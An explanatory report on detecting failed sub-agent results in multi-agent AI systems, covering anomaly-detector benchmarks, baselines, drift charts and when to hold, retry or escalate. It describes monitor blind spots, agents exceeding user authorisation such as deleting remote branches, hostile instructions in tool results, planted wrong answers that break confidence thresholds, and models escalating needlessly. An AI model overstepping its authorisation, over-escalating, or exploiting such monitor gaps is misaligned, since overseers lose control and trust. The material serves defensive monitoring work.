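Raising the threshold until most alerts are correct would require many calibration runs and lower the detection rate. For half the alerts to be correct when 1% of runs fail, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.64%, even if the detection rate stayed at 63%. Under the conformal rule, that takes at least 156 calibration runs for each baseline.

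### Why IBM's detectors score up to 98%

The results in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) look far better. The team, mostly from IBM Research, recorded runs of a stock-market assistant and a research and writing assistant. In both systems, an orchestrator directs other agents. They took 16 measurements from each run, including token counts, times, the number of steps and the number of distinct steps.

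Pathak and colleagues compared several detectors. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, learned from labelled good and bad runs and classified 98.0% of the stock-market runs correctly. Support vector data description (SVDD) learned its boundary from normal runs only and classified 96.5% correctly. On the research runs, XGBoost scored 94.8% and SVDD scored 89.6%. The researchers adjusted SVDD's settings on a validation set that apparently contained labelled anomalies, so it still relied partly on failure labels.

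Much of the difference from SILENT-Bench comes from how failure was defined. Naagarajan and Streif checked whether the database ended in the right state. Pathak and colleagues checked whether the run took the expected route, and labelled it anomalous if it contained an error, left the path an expert had set for the request, or called any agent or tool more than once. Under these rules, a run that uses the same tool to look up two share prices counts as a failure even if it compares them correctly, while a run that follows the path but reports the wrong price counts as a success.

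The detectors could also infer some of the labels from their measurements. For example, a run with more steps than distinct steps has repeated a step, which is almost exactly the rule for labelling a forbidden repetition. Both counts were among the most useful measurements.

XGBoost missed 13 of 438 anomalous stock-market runs in the test set, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. Pathak and colleagues found that the missed runs tended to be short and to follow a wrong path without an error or a repetition, so their measurements stayed within the normal range.

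Accuracy, the share of runs that a detector classifies correctly, is also confusing because it depends on what proportion of the runs are bad. About 62% of the stock-market runs were anomalous, so a detector that flagged every run would have been about 62% accurate. If only 1% of a company's runs fail, a validator that passes every run is 99% accurate even though it catches no failures.

The published percentages are precise enough to recover the counts behind SVDD's results. They fit a stock-market data set of 4,725 runs (525 requests, three system prompts and three models), although the paper gives the total as 4,275. The last row uses the precision formula.

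| SVDD on the test set | Stock market | Research and writing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.5% | 89.6% |
| Accuracy of flagging every run | 61.8% | 63.7% |
| Detection rate | 422/438 = 96.3% | 84/86 = 97.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 9/271 = 3.3% | 12/49 = 24.5% |
| Precision in the test | 97.9% | 87.5% |
| Precision if 5% of runs were anomalous | 60% | 17% |

On the research runs, accuracy was almost 90%, but a quarter of the normal runs triggered false alarms. If 5% of runs failed, reviewers would find five false alarms for every correct one.

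Pathak and colleagues suggest that the two detectors' remaining mistakes probably concern ambiguous runs, because the detectors' accuracy is higher than their human annotators' agreement score. But that score is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If both annotators labelled about 62% of the stock-market runs anomalous, the reported kappa of 0.976 means they agreed on roughly 98.9% of all the stock-market runs, which is higher than either detector's accuracy.

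### Errors by single agents in MAADBench

A validator at a handoff has to judge one agent's contribution, but IBM's labels cover a whole system's run. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tests how well individual contributions can be judged. Its agents work through artificial escape rooms. One agent finds the real clue among fakes, another solves the mathematics or programming problem in it, and a third uses the answer to adjust an instrument such as a thermometer. Each passes a structured record to the next. A program generates the rooms and the correct answers, so it can label every action as right or wrong without a human or a model judge.

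Ma and colleagues compared 25 detectors on 17,180 actions by agents running on five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. About 20% of the actions were wrong. Many of the detectors used call times, token counts and an embedding of everything the agents had written so far. The table gives the best detector for each kind of training data.

| What the detector learned from | Best detector | AUROC |
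|---|---|---|
| No labels | A small Gemma 4 model as judge | 0.596 |
| Correct actions only | DOMINANT, which models the links between agents | 0.702 |
| Labels for 5% of the wrong actions | DeepSAD, a relative of SVDD | 0.803 |
| All labels | XGBoost | 0.878 |

The second row corresponds to a baseline, and its score of 0.702 overstates how well baselines performed because it is the best of six attempts. The other five scored between 0.415 and 0.600. One likely reason for the low scores is that the detectors seem to have learned a single norm for all seven kinds of action and all five models. Pooling tasks as different as finding a clue and converting a temperature creates the same problem as using one baseline for digital and scanned invoices. The low scores are therefore little evidence of how separate baselines for each sub-agent and task class would perform, and Ma and colleagues did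 not report results for those.

The supervised results may instead overstate performance. Ma and colleagues split individual actions at random between training and test data, so actions from the same run could appear in both and share most of their text. They also set each detector's threshold to flag as many actions as were actually wrong, but that number would not be available to a validator in real use.

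Even with these advantages, XGBoost's scores imply that it caught about 59% of wrong actions and falsely flagged about 9% of correct ones. If 5% of actions were wrong, its precision would be roughly 26%, almost the same as in the first row of the alert table. Accuracy is again a poor guide, because passing every action would have scored about 80%. Random flagging scored 70.5%, and no detector trained on correct actions alone exceeded 75%.

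Errors that set off others are the most valuable to catch, but XGBoost caught them least often. In puzzles with several wrong actions, it found 38% of the first errors, 65% of the middle ones and 67% of the last. Detectors without labels for wrong actions often did worse on errors in puzzles the agents failed than in puzzles they still solved, which suggests that the errors that mattered most could look ordinary where they occurred.

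Results also varied with the model the agents used. With the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 as the judge, given a few examples, AUROC differed by up to 0.38 between agent models. A company should therefore test its validator on the model its sub-agent uses. Unlike SILENT-Bench, MAADBench has recent models and real handoffs, but its agents follow a fixed sequence of roles in rooms full of deliberate traps. Even with Claude Opus 4.8, they solved only 48% of the rooms.

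Model judges also used about a hundred times as much computing as the other detectors on MAADBench. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani credits such judges with high accuracy but rejects them for real-time use because each check takes 556 to 735 milliseconds. That delay matters if the validator checks every step, but hardly matters at a handoff, after a sub-agent has worked for several minutes.

Advani proposes a small neural network that reads an agent's steps in sequence and flags plans that do not fit the task or are incoherent. Standard unsupervised detectors reached an F1 score of at most 0.69 on this problem. F1 combines precision and detection rate, so it too depends on the share of test cases that are bad. Flagging every case scores 0.67 if half are bad, but less than 0.10 if 5% are. An F1 score from a balanced test set therefore does not predict performance at a real handoff.

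### Naming the step that went wrong

Some detectors also identify the step at which a run failed, which would help a reviewer know where to look. Naagarajan and Streif found that on retail tasks, always choosing the last step was correct in 96% of failed runs, so a method can appear very good at this without reading the run.

The way the runs were labelled explains this. To find the decisive step, a program replays the agent's changes on a fresh copy of the database and looks for the first change, such as cancelling a booking the customer wanted to keep, after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right final state. If an agent just stops, no such step exists, because the task could still be completed. By convention, the label then goes to the point where the agent gave up, usually the end of the run. Of 596 failures, only 66 (11.1%) had a decisive step that replay could confirm.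 Some failed runs had only one step, so any rule would pick the right one.

Naagarajan and Streif therefore subtract the accuracy of the best rule that ignores content:

lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best fixed rule.

The fixed rules always pick the first, middle or last step. To avoid a lucky choice of rule, the best one was also selected on a random half of the runs and tested on the other half. On airline tasks, the step with the most unusual activations matched the label in 53% of failed runs, compared with 88% for the last step, a lift of −0.35. On 38 failures with a confirmed decisive step, the best fixed rule was correct 44% of the time, hardly more than the 42.5% expected from random guessing in such short runs.

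Some methods keep an advantage after the correction. On the automatically generated runs in Who&When, the published system RAFFLES names the right step 51.6% of the time, compared with 15.9% for always naming the first step. But the best result in the original Who&When paper, 25.4%, is slightly below the 26.0% for always naming the second step. The correction depends on which fixed rules it includes, so a positive lift over three simple rules is a minimum requirement and does not prove understanding.

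Locating the error matters most when a system has to return to the last good step and try again. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a verifier to locate errors, using runs with labelled steps, and report that it outperforms the methods they compare it with. Unlike a baseline, which is built from normal work, the verifier needs marked errors, and a company will seldom have these for a new sub-agent. Its accuracy at locating errors also needs the same comparison with fixed rules.

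### Testing a validator fairly

A company can avoid most of these problems by testing the validator on the work of its own sub-agent before acting on any flag. During the test, the validator scores every result, but the orchestrator still receives them all, and the company later finds out which were bad. For invoices, it can check the results against the supplier's monthly statement. The statement does not depend on how many steps the sub-agent took, so the validator cannot do well on the test by reproducing the labelling rule.

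The test runs should come from a later period than the runs used to build the baseline and set the threshold. Runs of the same task should all be in the test set or all outside it. Each request in IBM's stock-market data appears in nine runs, and Pathak and colleagues do not report keeping those runs together, so their detectors may have learned from other attempts at the requests they were tested on. The company should also score the same test runs by step count alone. If detectors that use activations or embeddings do no better, they are not worth using.

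Rare failures make the detection rate hard to measure. At a failure rate of 1%, a test of 1,000 runs contains about ten failures. If the validator catches six, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from 26% to 88%. If it catches 32 of 50, the interval narrows to roughly 49% to 77%, but collecting 50 failures at a 1% failure rate takes about 5,000 runs.

If the company checks only the flagged results, it will not count the failures the detector missed, and checking a small sample of the rest may not find them either. In the second row of the alert table, about four of the roughly 895 runs that passed were bad. A random sample of 100 of those runs would miss all four about 62% of the time. Where no statement or other record confirms the results, the company has to review a much larger sample or accept that it knows its false-alarm rate far better than its detection rate.

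The company can get failures sooner by planting faults, such as removing a page from an old invoice or making the supplier database return an outdated record. Unlike the errors in Singh and Pawar's experiment, these faults have to be in place before the run begins, or they won't affect the sub-agent's behaviour. The company should report detection rates for planted and natural failures separately, because a missing page may disturb a run more than the sub-agent's own mistakes do.

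## Keeping a baseline valid as models, tools and tasks change

A validator that passes a test on live work can still fail a month later, because the sub-agent, its tools and its tasks keep changing. The company makes some of these changes itself and can start a new baseline the same day, but it can detect the others only from their effects.

| What changes | Who knows beforehand | What to do with the baseline |
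|---|---|---|
| Model version chosen by the company | The company | Start a new version |
| Model or settings behind an unchanged name | At most the provider | Watch the runs for a shift |
| The sub-agent's instructions | Whoever runs the sub-agent | Start a new version |
| A tool or data format | Usually the tool's owner | Start a new version if the change affects the work |
| The mix of tasks | Sometimes the company, for example before year-end | Split the class or reweight its runs |
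| What other agents send | The company, if it runs those agents | Treat a change to those agents as a change to this one |

Each baseline version needs a label listing what it depends on. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose such a record for financial institutions. In their design, a program scans each agent's configuration on a schedule and whenever someone edits it, and records the model, its provider and version, the agent's tools, and a hash of the instructions (a short code, computed from the text, that changes when the text does). If the invoice validator logs the same details with every run, the check can exclude baselines from other versions.

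Some measurements stay valid when the model changes. A supplier's usual invoice total is one example, because it describes the supplier. Tool calls, token counts and activations describe the sub-agent, so they need new baselines. Storing the two groups separately preserves much of the history.

### Tool changes that matter

A company that started a new baseline after every edit to a tool or its documentation would rarely have a complete one. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. It studies skills, written procedures that agents reuse for jobs such as deploying a service. A skill refers to many outside things, including web addresses, software versions and settings, and may fail when one of them changes.

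Their program, SkillGuard, first extracts these mentions. A language model then labels each as operational, if the procedure relies on it, or incidental, if it appears only in a comment or an example. For instance, the version number of a required software package is operational. SkillGuard checks only the operational mentions.

SkillGuard raised no false alarms on 599 control cases, while probes that checked values without making this distinction had a false-positive rate of 40%. The controls varied in difficulty: the skill was unchanged in 49, only the formatting differed in 300, and a value changed harmlessly in the other 250. Zero alarms in those 250 cases is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%, whereas Fan and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.6% for the whole set.

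SkillGuard also missed many real changes. Given a list of known changes, it found 76% with the best of five language models and 24% with the worst. In a live test on 49 skills, without such a list, it flagged 14. Twelve of these were among the 22 skills already confirmed as out of date, so it missed ten. The other two flags later proved correct. With the best model, it found every changed web address and version number, but only 60% to 67% of configuration changes, data format changes and features being phased out.

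A change to a tool can also make a baseline stale without breaking anything. If the supplier database starts returning the address and bank details in one reply instead of two, every good run needs one fewer call. This should not trigger a SkillGuard alarm, but the old average for tool calls is now too high.

### Changes behind an unchanged model name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine model providers disclose about changes after release. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five document a name that keeps a customer on one fixed version, and only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently refers to. For example, "deepseek-chat" has been available since May 2024, while the model behind it has gone through several versions. Providers can also change safety filters, hidden instructions or the rules that route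 requests between models, and none of the nine shows in its replies how a request was routed.

A company should request a fixed model version where one exists, but even that may not keep the baseline valid. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a provider's ordinary operations can change the configuration behind a dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, while the provider still regards it as the same model.

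One inexpensive way to detect that a model has changed is to track its log probabilities, which measure how likely the model considers each possible next token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes sending a one-token request at intervals, asking for one token back, and comparing the log probabilities over time. The method detected changes as small as a single step of further training. It requires a provider that returns log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. It also doesn't show whether a change affects a particular task, such as processing invoices.

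Repeating known-answer tasks, such as a set of old invoices with confirmed totals, comes closer to answering that question. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for comparing two versions on such a set:

*D* = the share of requests for which the two versions choose a different outcome.

The outcomes are types of action, such as answering, declining or escalating to a person. If a sub-agent used to return €1,240 and now returns €12,400, it has answered both times, so *D* doesn't change. *RADE* therefore recommends also scoring whether the answers are correct, and supplementing the permanent set of requests with a fresh set of unfamiliar ones.

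Some results will differ between runs even when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which found that the same version gave a different answer on a second attempt in 2.8% of cases in one measurement and 7.0% in another. Suppose 18 of 200 old invoices have a different outcome this month, so *D* is 9%. If the usual rate is 7%, or 14 invoices, 18 is well within chance. The company has to measure its usual rate by running the set twice on one version.

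### Other agents' answers

A threshold can fail even when the model, its instructions and the question stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. For each question, their system kept every option whose probability under the model met a threshold. They used conformal prediction to set that threshold from questions the models had answered alone, so that the kept options would include the correct one 90% of the time. Then they asked the questions again, each with an invented conversation in which other agents gave their answers.

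| What the model read | Correct option stayed in the set |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 90% |
| Other agents, all wrong | 74% |
| Other agents, divided | 94% |
| Other agents, all correct | 94% |

Losing a correct option is like a validator flagging a good result. By that analogy, the false-alarm rate was meant to stay within 10% but reached 26%, only when the other agents all gave the same wrong answer.

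The average understates the failure on uncertain questions. When Hu and Su pooled the four models into one system, it kept the correct option on 76% of all questions under this pressure. On the questions where it was least certain, the rate fell from its normal 87% to 47%. An attacker could exploit this without knowing the answers. Planting wrong answers only on the 10% of questions where the system was least confident cut the rate on those questions from 92% to 52%. The overall rate fell only from 90% to 86%, so a company that monitored only that rate might not investigate.

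The usual repairs didn't solve the problem. Reweighting the calibration questions to resemble the new ones changes nothing, because the two sets are identical. With a separate threshold for each model, Gemma stayed at 90%, but Mistral reached only 74%, Llama 72% and Qwen 61%. Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure did restore 90%, but the system, which acts alone only if a single option remains, then did so on only 3.6% of questions, down from 44.6%.

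These experiments used small models in a deliberately hostile setup, and they measured confidence in an answer rather than tool calls or run length. They still give a company reason to collect trusted runs inside the complete system, where the sub-agent reads the same kind of messages as in real work. A baseline built from those runs won't cover an attack that they never contained. A sub-agent that sees other agents' results should have a different task class from one that works alone. Before choosing a model, the company can measure how often each candidate abandons a correct answer when other agents disagree. In the experiments, ranking the models by this rate matched the order of their later losses fairly well.

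### Detecting a small shift

A small lasting change can go unnoticed for a long time if the validator judges each result separately. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart adds the deviations together:

*C*ᵢ = max(0, *C*ᵢ₋₁ + *z*ᵢ − 0.5), with an alarm when *C* exceeds 5.

Here *z*ᵢ is the deviation of run *i* from the baseline average, in standard deviations. Subtracting 0.5 brings the sum back towards zero while the runs stay near that average. This value is half the one-standard-deviation shift that the chart should detect quickly. The zero in the formula stops a series of low values from cancelling a later rise.

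The chart needs a measurement whose deviations average zero on good runs. Token counts can be used directly, but a combined anomaly score is never negative, so it first has to be standardised using its average and standard deviation over trusted runs.

In this invented series, invoice runs should average 420 output tokens with a standard deviation of 60. An unannounced change takes effect at run 5.

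| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 438 | 372 | 456 | 408 | 504 | 462 | 534 | 486 | 432 | 516 | 546 |
| *z* | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| *C* | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 |

No single run comes near a warning threshold of 3, but the sum passes 5 at run 11. The sum was last zero at run 4, which suggests that the change began at run 5. Runs 5 to 11 average about 497 tokens, which is an estimate of the new normal level.

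The statistics textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of observations before an alarm. The charts in the table also detect decreases, using a second sum that uses −*z*. The last column is for a chart that starts both sums at 2.5 instead of zero, which makes it more sensitive just after a restart.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Single-result limit at ±3 | CUSUM | CUSUM with head start |
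|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

CUSUM needs about a quarter as many runs as the single-result limit to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and raises fewer false alarms. The single-result limit detects a shift of three standard deviations slightly faster, so a validator should use both.

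At 1,000 runs a quarter, the CUSUM chart would still raise about two false alarms. Raising the alarm threshold from 5 to 6 increases the average gap between false alarms from 465 runs to 1,277, according to tables from the statistical software company SAS, but detecting a shift of one standard deviation then takes 12.4 runs instead of 10.4.

These averages assume independent runs that follow a bell curve around a known mean. A mean estimated from only 30 trusted runs will be wrong by at least a quarter of a standard deviation in about one baseline out of six. According to the SAS figures, an error of exactly that size would cause a false alarm every 139 runs on average instead of every 465.

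A company can instead compare a whole batch of recent runs with the baseline, provided it calibrates on batches of the right size. In a simulation by Narayanan and Nagaraj, setting the limit by comparing two halves of the baseline, a common shortcut, made it so tight that it flagged roughly 90% of the highest-risk agents whose behaviour had not changed. Calibrating with the same calculation the monitor uses in operation removed the problem.

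An alarm may only mean that the tasks have changed. Suppose short invoices need 5 calls and long ones need 10. If long invoices rise from 20% of the class to 50%, the average rises from 6 calls to 7.5, or one standard deviation in the earlier example, although the sub-agent works as before. The company can check for this quickly because it knows the page counts before the runs start. It can then recalculate the average with the new shares or split the class.

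### Which runs may update the baseline

A fixed baseline will eventually flag good work, but updating it with every accepted result can let bad work through. Suppose a sub-agent gradually skips more pages, and its average number of tool calls falls by 0.075 per run. After 60 runs, the average has dropped from 6 calls to 1.5, which is three standard deviations below the original. But if the baseline consists of the last 30 accepted runs, its average has fallen too. The latest run is typically only about 1.2 calls below that average, or 0.8 of the original standard deviation, so it passes.

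| Reference | If good work changes | If errors grow slowly | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of trusted runs | Flags good runs until someone replaces the set | The distance keeps growing | Deciding when to replace it |
| Rolling window of accepted runs | Adapts without help | Absorbs the errors | Very little |
| Runs admitted after a confirmed outcome | Adapts after a delay | Excludes errors that the outcome reveals | Confirmation, and weeks of delay |
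| Repeated known-answer tasks | Measures whether answers are still correct | Accuracy falls, if the tasks cover the error | Extra runs, and tasks that go out of date |

The company can combine these references. The anomaly score can use confirmed runs, while the CUSUM chart measures distance from a fixed set that is replaced only when the company decides to do so. If the chart raises an alarm, known-answer tasks help show whether the sub-agent is working differently or getting worse.

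Delayed admission still lets some flawed behaviour into the baseline. A sub-agent that reads only the first page returns the correct total for every one-page invoice. Those results match the supplier's statement, so the runs enter the baseline. The known-answer set therefore needs multi-page invoices, even if most current invoices are short.

A company can also test each update before adopting it. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes such a test for a tool that compares users' requests to coding agents with examples of good and bad practice. Users mark alerts as right or wrong, and the program uses their feedback to adjust the examples. It accepts the new set only if the AUROC on a fixed test rises by more than 0.005, rejects it if the AUROC falls by more than 0.01, and classes anything in between as marginal.

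The principle is useful, but the margin is too small for a test of this size. Fifty good and 50 bad test requests make 2,500 pairs, so a gain of 0.005 is 12.5 pairs. One bad request moving past 13 good ones in the ranking is enough to pass the gate. The program also learns only from alerts, so it gets no correction for the failures it missed.

### After a model upgrade

The routine should begin before the switch, while the provider still offers the old model. The company saves the old baseline under its version label and runs both models on the known-answer set. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends "compatibility gates", automatic checks that block an update if it fails set standards for safety and performance. For invoices, the standard might be that the new model gets at least as many totals right as the old one and makes no new kind of error on large amounts.

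The same runs can supply the first baseline for the new model, because the company can confirm each result immediately. It might want 30 successful runs to calculate the averages and 19 more to set a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the model succeeds 95% of the time, that takes about 52 old invoices. These invoices should resemble current work in length, language and supplier. The company should replace the calibration runs with confirmed live ones as they become available, because live work may include messages or documents that were missing from the test.

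The conformal rule can't flag anything until the 19 calibration runs are complete, so passing every unflagged result would leave the sub-agent unchecked when its behaviour is least familiar. One solution is to keep sending the old model's results to the orchestrator while the new model processes copies of the same invoices. The new model must use a test copy of any system it can change, or both models may enter the same invoice.

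If the old model is no longer available, a person should check every result from the new one before the orchestrator uses it. Checking 52 invoices at five minutes each takes a little over four hours, and each result the person finds correct adds a trusted run. Fixed rules and the suppliers' usual totals still apply during this period. Live work adds trusted runs too slowly for rare classes, so for those the company should use old invoices or keep the human check.

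Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a stricter rule in which a change of model can automatically remove an agent's validated status, and an agent without that status may not run. To regain it, an agent in the highest risk class must pass a set of tests and supply at least 500 samples of its reasoning for a new baseline. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their framework only in a simulation of 17 agents, so there is little evidence that 500 is the right number. The ban is easier to justify for a sub-agent that can pay money out than for one that only reads invoices.

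When the new baseline goes into use, the CUSUM chart should begin with the head start. The company should keep the old baseline as long as it might return to the old model.

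## What happens to a flagged result

An unusual run is often a good one, so a company needs a response that is acceptable whether the flag is right or wrong. The validator can issue a warning, hold the result, consult a person, make the sub-agent try again, give the task to a different agent or discard the result.

| Response | Cost if the result is bad | Cost if the result is good |
|---|---|---|
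| Pass with a warning | The full cost of the error, if the orchestrator ignores the warning | Very little, unless the orchestrator rejects the result |
| Hold | Delay to all work that needs the result | The same delay, for nothing |
| Retry | A second run, which may repeat the error | A second run, which may replace a good result with a bad one |
| Use a different agent | A second run, perhaps on a more expensive model | The same, plus a disagreement to settle if the answers differ |
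| Ask a person | The reviewer's time, and the error too if the reviewer misses it | The reviewer's time, and probably less attention for the next alert |
| Discard | Any usable parts of the result | The whole result, which leaves a gap in the finished work |

A hold only delays the decision, so it has to end in one of the other responses. A warning takes the least effort, but it works only if the orchestrator acts on it, and some of the agents in Singh and Pawar's chain lost the corrections they received. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored more than twenty models on how well they detected and recovered from sub-agents' errors. The scores ranged from 25 out of 100 for DeepSeek-R1 to 97 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study did not test warnings from a validator, and newer models have since replaced most of these, but the range is wide enough that a company should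 test its own orchestrator with planted warnings.

### Claude Code's warning on return

Claude Code's auto mode puts a security warning above a flagged sub-agent report and still delivers the report to the orchestrator. The flag comes from the classifier, a second language model that reviews actions a person would otherwise have to approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier also reads each task before a sub-agent starts and can block it. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its full action history, because the sub-agent may have read hostile instructions while working.

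According to the *permission modes* page of Anthropic's current documentation, if the classifier is unavailable, the report arrives with a different note, which contains an instruction for the orchestrator to verify the work before acting on it. The orchestrator can therefore distinguish a result that failed the check from one that was never checked.

The classifier compares actions with a list of block rules, then permitted exceptions, then what the user asked for, rather than with a statistical baseline. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent starts deleting branches on the remote server. The classifier should block this even if the agent has done the same in every earlier session, whereas a baseline built from those sessions would treat it as normal. If the agent used a permitted tool for the first time, the action would pass the classifier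 but raise the anomaly score.

The classifier is also a poor check on facts. Claude Code removes tool results from the requests it sends to the classifier, so that hostile text in a file can't influence the decision. Without the invoice, the classifier can't detect that €12,400 should be €1,240.

Anthropic reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised. That is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 8% and 30%. The classifier has a fast first stage that errs towards flagging actions and a slower second stage that reconsiders only the flagged ones. The first stage alone had 8.5% false alarms and 6.6% misses, so adding the second stage removed most false alarms but let more bad actions through. A company that holds results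 until a second check clears them can expect a similar trade-off.

These rates are for individual tool calls. Anthropic gives no rates for the check on return, and they can't be calculated from the per-call rates because the return check makes a single decision about the whole run.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives newer figures, again for actions rather than returned results. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The classifier blocked 89% of these commands, and the testers blocked 13.6%. On synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Neither figure replaces the 17%. Most of the misses Anthropic examined in the earlier test were actions the user seemed to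 have approved, which are harder to judge than a plainly dangerous command.

The testers' results suggest that relying on people is risky. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its classifier does better than people. Still, real users also approve 97% of permission requests, though they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People apparently look harder at an occasional substantial question than at a stream of small ones, so it makes sense to send them few alerts.

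### When a hold is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a flagged result is wrong, *L* the cost of letting a wrong result through, and *D* the cost of delaying a good one. Passing the result costs *pL* on average. Holding it costs (1 − *p*)*D*, if the hold leads to a correction and the time spent correcting a real error counts as unavoidable. The validator should therefore hold when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently when *p* > *D*/(*L* + *D*).

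For a routine invoice, an error might cost €30 in staff time to recover the money, and a delay might cost €5. For a large payment, an error might cost €20,000, and a delay might cost €100 in lost discount. The values of *p* below are the precisions that Naagarajan and Streif calculated for failure rates of 5% and 1%.

| | Routine invoice | Large payment |
|---|---|---|
| Hold if *p* exceeds | 14.3% | 0.5% |
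| *p* = 25%: cost of passing against holding | €7.50 against €3.75: hold | €5,000 against €75: hold |
| *p* = 6%: cost of passing against holding | €1.80 against €4.70: pass with a warning | €1,200 against €94: hold |

The same flag can therefore justify a hold for one sub-agent and only a warning for a more reliable one. For large payments, the company may need to hold even unflagged results. At a failure rate of 5%, about 2.1% of the runs that passed Naagarajan and Streif's detector would still be bad. Letting a large payment through after such a pass would cost about €420 on average, compared with €98 for holding it.

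A person's time costs money whether the result is good or bad. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, build their rule on this cost. If a review costs *r* and always prevents the error, a result should go to a person when *pL* > *r*. In practice a company pays for both the review and the delay, and reviewers miss some errors. If they catch a share *v*, asking a person is worthwhile when

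*pvL* > *r* + (1 − *p*)*D*.

If checking the routine invoice takes five minutes and costs €3, then at *p* = 25% the right-hand side is €6.75 and a perfect reviewer saves €7.50. The review therefore pays only if the reviewer catches at least 90% of the errors. Someone with the invoice at hand should do far better than Anthropic's testers, but might not reach 90% at the end of a long day.

### Models that decide for themselves

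A company might instead let the sub-agent or orchestrator decide when to ask for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases. The model then made a prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a model from the same family. For two models the estimate exceeded 100%, so they would usually escalate even when the rule was almost always right. Without the accuracy statement, models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

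Stating the costs of errors and reviews helped some models. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the best policy is to escalate when accuracy is below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62.0% of the time without the costs and 63.9% with them. Longer reasoning alone did not help, but combining it with stated costs raised the figure to 78.8%. For GPT-5-mini, the same combination raised it from 64.7% to 87.1%.

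Further training on worked examples of the cost calculation brought Qwen3.5-9B to 100%, apart from one borderline case. This is less impressive than it sounds because the prompt gave the accuracy and the costs, and an ordinary program could do the multiplication. Without the accuracy figure in the prompt, the trained model made one up and chose correctly in only 48% to 68% of cases at the four-to-one cost ratio. The difficult part is estimating *p*, which the company can do from its records of past flags. A program can then apply the rule without a model.

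### Why retries do not make accepted results more reliable

Retrying until a result passes looks like a cheap alternative to a review. Suppose that 90% of a sub-agent's results are correct, and that 95% of correct results and 40% of wrong ones pass the validator. In 1,000 tasks, 855 correct and 40 wrong results pass, so

share of accepted results that are wrong = 40/(855 + 40) ≈ 4.5%.

The validator rejects the other 105 results. If these tasks are retried and the second attempts are independent of the first, about 90 correct results and 4 wrong ones pass, so the share of accepted results that are wrong is again 4.5%. Retries finish more tasks, but the number of accepted errors rises from 40 to about 44. A person who examined the 105 rejected results instead would find 60 wrong ones.

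The assumed 40% is not especially pessimistic. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a test in which a language model checking mathematical answers had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. If this means the model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, then 4.3% of the answers it accepted would be wrong when 90% of all answers are right.

Real retries usually do worse than in this calculation, because the tasks that fail the first check tend to be the hard ones. Suppose the sub-agent is right on 99% of 800 easy invoices and 54% of 200 hard ones, which is still 90% overall. About 61 of the 105 rejected results are then for hard invoices, and 13.5% of the results accepted on the second attempt are wrong.

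In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in programming tasks. They let models retry until their code passed a standard set of tests, then used a more thorough set to find errors the first set missed. The share of accepted programs with errors grew with the number of attempts allowed. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if attempts were free. The models are old, and these tests never rejected a correct program, unlike most validators.

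Sending the task to a different agent helps if that agent is more accurate. If the new agent is right 97% of the time, even on the hard tasks left over, about 1.3% of the results accepted by the same validator would be wrong. If it is only as accurate as the first agent, that share would stay at 4.5%. In the programming tests, some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

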